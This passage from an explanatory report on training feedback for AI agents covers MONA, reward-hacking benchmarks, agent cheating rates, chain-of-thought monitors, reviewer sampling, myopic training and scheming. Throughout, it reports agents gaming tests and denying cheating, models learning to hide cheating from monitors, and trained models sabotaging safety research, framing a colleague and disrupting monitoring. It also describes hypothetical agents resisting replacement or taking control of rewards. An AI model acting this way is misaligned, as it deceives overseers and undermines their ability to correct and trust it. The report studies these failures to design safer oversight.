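Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supported a version of process-based supervision that avoids rewarding tampering. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked out what the idea depends on through a long discussion with Karnofsky. In Byrnes's reconstruction, the system first thinks for a while without access to the internet or to people. It then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. In a small fraction of cases, people rate the proposal before anyone carries it out. Training uses the rating to adjust only the thinking done since the previous step.

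Byrnes later noted that this idea is now called MONA. In his account, the overseer needs to understand little of the system's thinking. The system could reason for five hours in a way nobody can read, and the method would still count as process-based as long as the system was cut off from the world during that time. In Ought's version, by contrast, people supervise the reasoning itself. Byrnes at first assumed that Karnofsky meant something similar, and objected that every readable step is the outcome of an unreadable process. Karnofsky's version allows for this and relies on the same protection as MONA. If the system gains a little unauthorised influence and this helps with the task, training doesn't reinforce doing so.

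Byrnes agreed that the method solves this problem, but pointed out that training would still favour proposals that look better than they are. The system's explanations would grow more elaborate and could turn into manipulation, or into false statements on points the auditor can't check. Byrnes thought this much less dangerous than rewarding a system for escaping control. That seems right, but the auditor still has to work harder as the system gets better at explaining itself.

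He was more troubled by how much an auditor would need to know. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the auditor can't tell without understanding the design and a good deal of metallurgy. To move the project forward, the ratings also have to favour this proposal over thousands of others that look just as sensible. At the extreme, auditing one step means redoing most of the project up to that point.

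Requests for information are especially hard to judge. A system might propose spending $225 on a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor doesn't know whether the system is really unsure, only whether they are themselves. The system may already know the answer and propose the purchase because it has learned that auditors like cautious steps.

Byrnes concluded that very capable systems trained this way might achieve little of significance. He assumed they would learn somewhat as brains do, and said his argument might not apply to language models. He thought the AI systems of the time might lose no capability at all. The strength of his objection also depends on the job. An engineer who has built pipelines before, and who has the agent's code, logs and hand-over records, starts with much of the context that the aeroplane auditor lacked. If the agent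 says it doesn't know the warehouse's date format, the engineer can search the records to see whether the agent has already read it. The objection is harder to answer in original research, where nobody has done similar work.

### Cheating in short and long chains of tasks

If longer tasks led to more cheating, oversight would become more important as it became harder. Thaman (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks covered data pipelines, log analysis, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. Models did them individually or in chains of up to seven, where later tasks needed the results of earlier ones. Every task could be solved honestly, but models could also take shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or using grading information they could access. Thaman followed common practice in public benchmarks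 rather than adding these weaknesses on purpose. The instructions didn't mention monitoring.

One program graded the results and another searched the logs for cheating, so a run could be graded correct and still be flagged for cheating. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found cheating in 47 of the 50 flagged runs and in none of the 50 unflagged ones.

Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks and increased moderately up to four. It jumped at five, then levelled off or fell slightly. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task, the first that the grader judges by something the agent can't see, such as performance on hidden records. The agent can check its own work on the first four tasks, for instance by counting rows, but it can't confirm that honest work will pass the fifth, so it has more reason to take a shortcut.

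The explanation is plausible, but chain length and the type of task changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The levelling-off after five tasks supports Thaman's explanation, since an effect of length alone should have kept growing. But chains of small tasks with definite answers, such as checking whether dates are valid, showed the same general trend at lower rates, so length may have some effect of its own. At length five, models cheated in 2.3% of those chains and 8.1% of the main ones. A clearer test would move the hidden check to second place in some chains and leave it out of others. It would also need more data, because each model attempted only five chains of each length, which means that with 13 models, 8.1% is about five chains out of 65.

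The length of a chain in a test also doesn't show how far ahead the model's training optimised. The closest evidence on training comes from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

This fits the worry about outcome reward, but Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in all of their later training. The gap may exist because the examples taught V3 not to cheat, rather than because the rewards taught R1-Zero to cheat. R1-Zero's rewards were also for single answers, so the comparison is about outcome reward and not about long horizons. Thaman also reports that the gap appeared in all four families of tasks, with V3's rates between 0.4% and 0.8%. That breakdown deserves little weight, because V3's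 rates are lower than a single cheat would produce. Each model attempted ten instances per family, so even if every instance had six graded steps, one cheat would give a rate of 1.7%.

Harder versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but the same shortcuts. An honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had never cheated on the standard tasks but did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. Those two increases are too small to be reliable on their own, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be chance. A company that tests its agent on easy jobs may therefore underestimate how often it will cheat on harder real ones.

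Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by limiting access to files, varying intermediate outputs, verifying steps and protecting the grader. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Step verification alone reduced cheating to 4.4%, and no single measure got it below 3.8%. Securing the environment is therefore worth doing under either kind of feedback, but it may need repeating as agents improve, and the remaining 0.8% includes only cheating that the program could detect. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of much longer software tasks, also suggests that good checks work. Agents tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but no attempt earned a reward.

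### How often current agents cheat

The models in Thaman's experiment are now old, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives more recent figures. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

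| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be noise, so frequent cheating isn't inevitable in current agents, but the results don't show which part of a developer's training made the difference. Even the lowest rate would produce about eight dishonest runs in a thousand. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

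Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Asking the agent beforehand not to cheat may not help either. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero cites, adding "Please do not cheat" to the instructions left the cheating rate at 80%.

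### What a monitor can teach

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can catch much of their cheating by having a second model read that reasoning. Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could see, 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit justification. The models usually described the shortcut as a sensible way to save time, so a monitor has to recognise cheating even when the model doesn't call it that. In the other 28%, the reasoning contained no such justification, and a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed them.

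A developer who has such a monitor may want to penalise whatever it flags. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose research Rogero summarises, found that this can teach a model to hide its intentions while still cheating. The reason is the same as in the argument about outcomes. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 30% of the time, while cheating always passes. Passing adds 1 to the reward, and a flag from the monitor subtracts 1.

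| Kind of attempt | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheating that the reasoning reveals | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal | 1 | 1 |

Penalizing flagged cheating makes honest work more rewarding than open cheating, but hidden cheating is still the most rewarding of all. If hidden cheating occurs even occasionally, training can make it common. The number of flags then falls towards zero, as it would if the model had become honest. Leaving flagged attempts out of the training data has a similar effect, because training still reinforces the cheating that isn't flagged.

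It is safer to keep the monitor out of the reward and use it to choose which runs people investigate. If the monitor finds that agents are exploiting a badly designed test, the developer can repair the test. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the flags disappear, this still selects to some degree for models the monitor can't catch.

Step feedback has the same problem, because an engineer's step ratings are also a monitor that feeds into the reward, and the engineer can rate only what they notice. Even with a one-step horizon, training rewards any step that deceives the engineer. A company that relies on ratings therefore needs to check the work in some way that never affects the reward.

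Written reasoning is useful evidence when it reveals a problem, such as a shortcut that the model describes and then takes. Reasoning that reveals no problem is much weaker evidence that there was none, because models sometimes leave out things that influenced them, and training may have made these omissions more common.

### How much a reviewer can read

At five minutes per step, an engineer can read 40 steps in an afternoon, but a 2,000-step job would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) argues that once agents write more code than developers can review, oversight comes to depend entirely on automated tests.

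The engineer could read a random sample. If they read a fraction $f$ of the steps and recognise a faulty one with probability $c$, the chance that they catch at least one of $k$ faulty steps is

$$1 - (1 - fc)^k$$

If reviewers read 5% of the steps, which takes a little over eight hours, and recognise 80% of the faults they see, they have a 98% chance of catching at least one instance of a fault that occurs 100 times. The chance falls to 56% for a fault that occurs 20 times and 4% for one that occurs once. Sampling can therefore give training enough examples of a bad habit to discourage it, which is why Karnofsky's version needs only occasional audits. But it provides almost no protection against a single disastrous action, so the harness should hold every deletion, payment or change of permissions for approval, however the other steps are reviewed.

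Reviewers also get tired, and a good agent makes this worse. If one step in 200 is faulty, someone who approves everything without reading will be right 99.5% of the time, and their record will look excellent until they approve a serious fault. An AI reviewer can read all 2,000 steps without tiring, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. It proposes building opportunities to cheat into the task so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This measures the agent's behaviour without relying on anyone's attention, though it covers only the planted opportunities.

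When several agents share their work, rejecting a bad step may not stop other agents from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company should therefore remove rejected work from the shared record and restart the agents that have already read it.

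A reviewer may also approve every step and still end up with a result that nobody would have approved. During the rebuild, the engineer might let the agent read the till records, write to the managers' reports and run jobs overnight, each for a good reason. Together, these permissions give the agent standing control over the company's figures, which the engineer would probably have refused if the agent had asked for everything at once. Someone has to review the accumulated permissions as a whole, because rating each step separately doesn't assess their combined effect.

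Zhao and colleagues measured a similar problem in software. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the features in combination, as the written specification required. In a database task, for example, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and a hidden test might check that it can join them, group the rows and filter the result in a single query.

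The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap tended to grow with the size of the program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Among programs whose reference version had under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, which means that an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

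Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Some of it clearly was, as with a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would produce the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits failure at least as well as cheating. Either way, the overseer is misled about the program's quality. Giving agents more time to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

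### Signs that oversight is failing

Rising step scores with flat hidden-data results are a warning sign, and so is a widening gap on other long tasks between scores on the tests that earn reward and scores on separate tests that don't. The separate tests should include combinations of features and realistic use, because more tests of single features would probably miss the problem. They must also stay separate, because if the team uses them to choose which version of the agent to keep, they become part of what it is optimising.

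Gains that nobody can explain also need investigation. If the share of successful rebuilds rises from 30% to 80% in a week, someone should be able to point to what the agent now does better. A sudden fall in effort can be just as informative. In *SWE-Marathon*, attempts to cheat used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. The company can compare successful runs on the same job and first read those that used the fewest tokens. Some will contain a clever and legitimate solution, so the company shouldn't penalise the agent for low token use alone.

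Reviewers can also test their own understanding by writing a sentence or two, before approving a step, on what it does and why the job needs it, without looking at the agent's description. If they can't, they have been rating the description rather than the step. The company should then withhold approval and either have the agent break the step into smaller ones or find a reviewer who knows that part of the system. If the share of steps that no reviewer can explain keeps rising, the agent is producing work faster than people can understand it, and high ratings no longer show that anyone has checked it.

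## What goals each kind of training may produce

A reviewer can determine what an agent did at each step, but not what it would do with more freedom. Suppose two pipeline agents behave identically during training. One cares only about the rating of its current step, while the other wants its own pipeline to stay in service next year. If the company decides to replace the pipeline, only the second agent has a reason to interfere. It would therefore help to know whether the time horizon of training determines the time horizon of a system's goals. Each side has several good arguments, but there is very little direct evidence.

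### The case for short-term goals

Barak and Edelman argued in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that systems trained on short-term objectives need not acquire long-term goals. They say an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. Long-term goals, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, require planning over years and dealing with many other people. Winning a game of chess and writing software to a specification are short-term goals. The whole 40-step rebuild is also short-term by that standard, whether the company rewards every step or only the final test.

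The essay responds to the fear that AI systems will take control of the world away from people. Barak and Edelman argue that this could happen only if systems with long-term goals were far more useful than all others in several key fields. Otherwise, people could defend themselves with equally capable short-term systems. They expect developers to train many powerful systems on short-term objectives, partly because the learning signal can shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. Such training would consistently produce a long-term goal only if pursuing that goal correlated with scoring well in the short term.

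Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI programmer that is rewarded whenever its code passes tests. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work, so it could write a faulty test now, accept a low score for it and collect easy rewards later. They think it wouldn't, because training maximised the reward for each task separately rather than the total across tasks. Farquhar and colleagues later trained agents in nearly this situation, and the agents learned to write trivial tests only when training counted the later reward.

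Another example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that learned to predict one token at a time. When such a model generates a long text, it could improve its total score by repeating the word "blah". The first few repetitions are very improbable, but after about ten, another "blah" is almost certain. If ordinary text averages 3 bits of surprise per token and the first ten repetitions total 100 bits, then 1,000 tokens of ordinary text total 3,000 bits, while 1,000 tokens of repetition total little more than 100, which is a better score. GPT-3 wrote ordinary text anyway, because training had rewarded it only for predicting the next token in text written by people.

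Both examples show that a system doesn't automatically pursue the sum of its rewards. They are weaker evidence about systems that, unlike GPT-3, understand how training works. According to a footnote in the essay, training in short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, though the essay suggests that avoiding this would be easier than giving a long-term system the right goals.

### How long-term goals could arise anyway

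The 2022 exchange about outcome rewards and tampering, described in the previous section, was a discussion of this essay. The participant who argued that later checks could teach a system to tamper more carefully also concluded that every time a business checks further into the future and trains on what it finds, it rewards systems for looking further ahead. This can happen even if no single system's goals change. Suppose 95% of the candidate systems care only about this hour's score and 5% care about something years away. The 95% tamper whenever it raises the score, while the 5% hold back because getting caught would hurt them later. If the business discards every system it catches, it keeps the 5%.

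The same participant also made an argument that doesn't depend on any tampering. A system with almost any long-term goal would try to score well in training if it understood that the algorithm would change its goal in response to a low score. Among short-term goals, only the narrow goal of scoring well produces the same behaviour. Training could therefore push a system towards either kind of goal, and its behaviour in training wouldn't reveal which. The participant estimated about a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes.

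One of the essay's authors replied that a system with some unrelated long-term goal has to work out in each episode that scoring well serves that goal. A system that simply aims to score well can draw on what it learned over millions of training episodes, so it should usually score better. The author also pointed out that the essay's argument fails only if long-term goals arise nearly every time. The participant agreed that occasional failures would be much less bad, but doubted that developers could tell which of their systems were the failures.

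Counting the goals compatible with training is a poor guide to which one an agent will learn, unless training picks among them roughly at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) makes this assumption explicitly. It proves that an agent that learns a random goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, and that the share of compatible goals with this effect rises with the discount factor. For example, suppose a goal assigns 3 points to being shut down and 1 point to every step the agent keeps running. Running forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent avoids shutdown only if $\gamma$ is above two thirds. The theorem also assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that the discount factor is high and that the new situation is very unlike training. It explains why a distant horizon would be dangerous, but not how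 likely an agent is to acquire one.

### A dispute over myopic training

In 2020, a critic of myopic training started a debate on an online forum with three arguments against it. One was that an overseer would have to predict where each action leads, and the critic thought that rating AlphaGo's moves this way would have set the program back by years or decades. A defender replied that somebody has to make predictions in any case, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action.

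The critic's second argument was that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval of action $a$ in state $s$. For any such approval, a designer can construct a reward that makes the same behaviour optimal under ordinary training:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. Suppose the engineer's approval of a repair is 0.7, the best approval available at the next step is 0.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The equivalent reward is $0.7 - 0.72 = -0.02$. Ordinary training adds back the discounted value of the next step, 0.72, which gives 0.7. Under either method, the agent does best by finding actions with high approval, so the same kinds of thinking are useful. If the engineer approves of steps that help the rest of the rebuild, the agent benefits from working out which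 steps will help.

This shows that a one-step optimisation horizon can't guarantee short-sighted thinking, and the defender agreed. But it doesn't show that the two methods are equally dangerous. Another participant pointed out that every policy, even acting at random, is optimal for some reward, so we can't tell from the existence of an equivalent reward whether people would ever write it down.

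The equivalence also fails if the agent can influence its own training, the case Farquhar and colleagues later designed MONA for. The critic's third argument was that myopic training would have only a small practical advantage in this case. The critic reasoned that tampering with training code is difficult, so an agent that managed it would probably have intended to, and the real task is to prevent that intention. This argument looks less reassuring after the incident with OpenAI's internal message system, although nobody has shown whether the models found that opening by accident.

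Manipulating the overseer is easier than tampering with code. Suppose an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts the paragraphs that will follow, is persuaded by the propaganda in them, and rates the opening more highly as a result. An overseer who can't predict the agent's work in that much detail can't be manipulated this way, but the critic thought that such an overseer would also be unable to rate the early steps of a complicated engineering project. If so, any overseer whose ratings are good enough to train a highly capable agent would also be open to this manipulation.

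The defender mainly answered that small errors in approval do less harm than small errors in a long-run reward. An agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting bonus points, because it was rewarded for points rather than for finishing the race. A person rating each action wouldn't have approved of driving in circles.

The defender's claim has to be about which errors people make, because errors of the same size can lead to the same worst-case loss under either kind of training. If every reward in a 40-step task is wrong by up to 0.05, the agent may choose a policy that is worse than the best one by up to $2 \times 40 \times 0.05 = 4$ points. If the ratings are meant to equal the best achievable future reward and are also wrong by up to 0.05, the agent may lose up to 0.1 at each step, which also adds up to 4 over 40 steps. A simple formula for reward can contain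 a loophole that nobody has thought about, whereas someone who rates an action at least looks at it.

The two also disagreed about whether that look is enough. The critic argued that if an overseer approves of actions that should lead to more berries, the agent will learn to acquire money, tools and influence, because these do lead to more berries. The defender replied that the overseer would stop approving once the agent tried to take over the world to get berries. The critic answered that an equally watchful person could subtract reward for the same behaviour. By the end, both thought the main question was whether people can judge actions other than by estimating their consequences. The defender expected overseers, with AI help, to remain more capable than the agents they trained, and conceded that myopic training has little advantage if they don't.

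In the loan experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, myopic training prevented the hack when the approval came from a judgement of the step, but not when it came from a simulated outcome. These results support part of each position. The experiments didn't test what the agents would pursue in other settings.

### Selection that lengthens the horizon

A developer can also lengthen the horizon accidentally. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent repeatedly plays against its past self. In an example with invented numbers, cooperating loses the agent 1 point now and gains it 3 points in the next round. With a discount factor of 0, training should teach it never to cooperate.

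Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Over ten rounds, an agent that always cooperates scores $9 \times 3 - 10 = 17$ points and one that never does scores 0, so the replacement step favours cooperation even though each learner's own training still ignores the future. Simple learning algorithms behaved myopically on their own, as intended, but often stopped doing so under population-based training. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also sometimes failed the test. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier investment, fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

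The pipeline company would do something similar if it trained ten versions of its agent on one-step ratings and kept the version that passed the hidden-data test most often. Choosing once among ten versions is weak selection, but the selection would be stronger if the company repeated it every week and trained further from each winner.

### Long episodes

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether AI systems might behave well during training to gain power later. A system would do this only if it cared about something after the training episode ends, so he considers where such a beyond-episode goal could come from and how the length of episodes affects goals.

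If each episode lasts a month, training penalises the model for ignoring consequences that arrive within the month, which encourages it to plan. Training can't penalise it for ignoring later consequences, because they don't affect the score. Training also works against a model that gives up reward this month for the sake of next year, but not against one that scores well now because that best protects its plans for next year. The same reasoning applies to episodes that last five minutes.

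Carlsmith nevertheless thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on longer episodes will be more used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so less would have to change for it to start caring about what happens after the episode ends. He also suspects that a model that already cares about a month or a year would more readily extend its concern indefinitely, but says he can't justify this.

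A model that wants only reward within the episode is also more dangerous when episodes are long. In a month-long episode, a slow attempt to take control of the reward process could increase the model's reward before the episode ends, while in a five-minute episode the model has little to gain from one. A company therefore can't rule out month-long schemes just because its agent has no goals beyond the episode.

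People disagree about how far a goal would extend past the longest training episode. In another online discussion, one participant noted that feedback delays from one second to one month already span a factor of about 2.6 million, while going from one month to two years adds only a factor of 24, so a system that generalised over the first range might well generalise over the second. The other participant replied that long tasks differ in kind. Reducing reported crime over the next 100 minutes has almost nothing to do with reducing it over a year, so a system is more likely to carry over something general, such as a motivation to follow instructions. But a motivation to do what people would rate highly fits the training data just as well, and it would lead to different behaviour when the system can fool the people rating it.

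### Short episodes aimed at distant results

A company that wants an AI system to maximise the company's profit over the next year can't train it on thousands of year-long attempts, but it could reward the system for short pieces of work that look likely to raise the year's profit. Carlsmith points out that this is a deliberate attempt to make the system care about something that never affects its reward. The system has a beyond-episode goal if the attempt succeeds, but may care only about the evaluator's opinion if it fails.

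He gives two reasons for thinking that success could be dangerous. First, the length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead the system looks, because the evaluator can predict as far ahead as it likes. Second, predictions are less precise than real results. An evaluator may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will seriously harm everyone else along the way. Training then can't distinguish a system that wants honest success from one that wants success by any means.

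In the discussion of the 2022 essay, Edelman, commenting as benedelman, described an agent rewarded for predicted long-term consequences as a middle ground that still felt closer to a long-term agent. This matters for MONA because under foresight approval the engineer judges how useful each step is for what comes later. In the pipeline, "later" ends at step 40, and the engineer can state that limit. If the engineer starts to favour steps that will keep the pipeline useful for years, the training still has a one-step optimisation horizon, but it now rewards the agent for serving a result well outside the episode. Restricting which outcomes the engineer considers when approving steps may therefore matter as much for the agent's goals as restricting $\gamma$ does for hacks.

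Developers already give feedback of this kind when they train a model to be harmless. If a user asks for help building a bomb, the developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years, although the training episode ends with the reply. People also don't want an AI system to complete today's task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century from now. As Carlsmith says, developers are already asking the model to care about later effects. A model could satisfy the training with a simpler habit, such as refusing requests that mention bombs, but developers generally hope for more because such a habit won't cover harms that nobody listed.

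An AI system doesn't always need long-term goals to help with a long task. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. A system that cares only about approval of its next suggestion could help them succeed if they can recognise good suggestions. If they judge suggestions poorly, Carlsmith expects them to get plans that sound good but don't work, which is a much smaller problem than plans designed to take power. He thinks such systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, but expects people to train systems with long-term goals anyway. The approach also depends on producing a system that cares only about approval, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

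### Reward hacking that spreads

The best experimental evidence on how training changes goals comes from models that learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let models learn reward hacks on coding tasks, then tested them on unrelated ones. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling models during training that hacking is acceptable. These models still hacked but didn't become misaligned in other ways.

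Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The model's instructions described the possible hacks. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misalignment into a score between 0 and 1. The five hacking runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes. With an inoculation prompt, models that hacked scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

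Another replication found a less consistent effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Some learned about the hacks from their instructions, and others from invented articles and papers added to their earlier training. The table gives results for some of the runs in which the models learned to hack.

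| Model and source of its knowledge | Average over six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, instructions | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |

Most of the highest average misalignment came from one test, and that run's comparison model, which was trained without hacks, had also become somewhat more misaligned. Jose and Stastny also report that this replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Reward hacking can therefore lead to wider misalignment, but how much depends on the model and the training.

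In the test where models could frame a colleague, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can invent the evidence. Doing so would give it more influence in the future, but its training had never rewarded influence, or anything that happened after a coding problem ended. This is evidence against the idea that a short reward horizon confines a system's behaviour to the short term. Shortening the optimisation horizon wouldn't have prevented it either, because ending a program before the tests run is a hack that takes only one step.

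The results don't show that the models had acquired a lasting goal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mention another interpretation, that training on bad behaviour makes a model adopt the character of an assistant that behaves badly in general. If so, how far ahead the model plans may depend more on the character it has picked up from human writing than on the reward.

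Dubiński and colleagues also found that remedies can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to use a format resembling its training code. Further training on up to 10,000 good examples didn't fully remove the effect. After inoculation prompting, harmless instructions similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the model trained on its own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning. A company that has trained an agent on hackable coding tasks should therefore test its behaviour in settings that resemble those tasks, as well as in ordinary conversation.

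### The missing experiment

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make such behaviour more common. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, saved at successive points in training. Each version answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judged whether the answers contained reasoning of that kind.

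The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after it had learned from preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, it reached 46.1% at step 200 and then fell to 11.8% in the final version. The peak may be noise, since the rates at the neighbouring checkpoints were 34.2% and 38.2%, and two judges agreed on only 55% of the answers there. The later fall is much clearer, but the experimenters capped the length of the answers. If training had made the model's reasoning longer, some of the fall could be due to later versions reaching the limit before they finished. The test also measures what a model writes in response to a prompt, which may differ from what it would do.

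Alparslan and colleagues didn't vary episode length, and no published experiment appears to have done so while measuring goals or power-seeking, so most claims about how horizons affect goals rest on argument. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same 40-step jobs with the same step scores, changing only how many later steps' scores count in training. Other copies would train on episodes of different lengths, with the total amount of work held constant. At the end of a new job, each agent could give up a little of its score to make its pipeline harder to replace next year. The experimenters would also have to ask each agent to plan for next year, because an agent that doesn't make this trade may not care about next year or may not have noticed the option.

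## Choosing the feedback for a given task

Nobody has measured how the training horizon affects an agent's goals, so a company has to choose its feedback using criteria it can check before training starts. Five questions cover most of these criteria. Their order matters because the early answers rule out some kinds of feedback, and the later ones help compare the drawbacks of the rest.

### Five questions

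The choice of feedback depends on whether the company can measure the result, how soon, and how reliably. If the result arrives after training has to end, the company has to rely on people's judgements of the work. If it arrives in time, the company still needs to know how often the test passes bad work. How much error it can tolerate depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the hidden-data test wrongly passes 2% of faulty pipelines and only 1.5% of attempts are correct, 57% of rewarded attempts are faulty. If 35% of attempts are correct, fewer than 4% of rewarded attempts are faulty. A test that passes a small share of bad work is therefore a poor reward for a weak agent, even if it would suit a strong one.

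To check whether the agent could influence the measurement, an engineer can list everything the agent can read or change before the score arrives, including the opinions of anyone who supplies a rating. The company can then tell the agent to get a high score by any means and see whether it succeeds. If all 50 of 50 attempts fail, the agent's true success rate at cheating could still be about 6%, and the company will have to repeat the test as the agent improves. Preventing the agent from influencing the measurement is often easier than changing the training, so it is worth trying first.

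To test whether a competent person can judge the steps without seeing the result, two engineers can separately score the same steps, some of which contain planted faults. If they miss most of the faults or keep disagreeing, the steps are too large or the engineers lack information.

The company has to weigh the harm an undetected failure could do against the performance it can give up to avoid one. Suppose an agent given ordinary training does 80% of jobs well and hides a serious fault in 2%, while one trained with a short optimisation horizon does 65% well and hides a fault in 0.2%. Suppose also that the company notices all the other failures and discards the work. The short horizon means 15 fewer good jobs and 1.8 fewer hidden faults per hundred jobs, so it is worthwhile if a hidden fault costs more than about eight times what a good job earns. The company can only estimate the rate of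 hidden faults, and to do so it must audit a sample of jobs far more thoroughly than it could afford to audit them all.

| Answers | Feedback that fits |
|---|---|
| The result arrives in time, the agent can't influence it, and the agent succeeds fairly often | Outcome reward |
| The same, but the agent almost never succeeds | Outcome reward on short episodes that grow longer, or with progress checks added |
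| The result arrives weeks later, when the agent's part is over | Hindsight feedback on the whole piece of work |
| The agent could influence the result, and people can judge the steps | Step feedback, with a short optimisation horizon if a hidden failure would do serious harm |
| No result arrives in time, and people can judge the steps | Foresight approval with a short optimisation horizon |
| No result is trustworthy, and people can't judge the steps | None until the company finds smaller steps or better judges |

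### Adding step and outcome rewards

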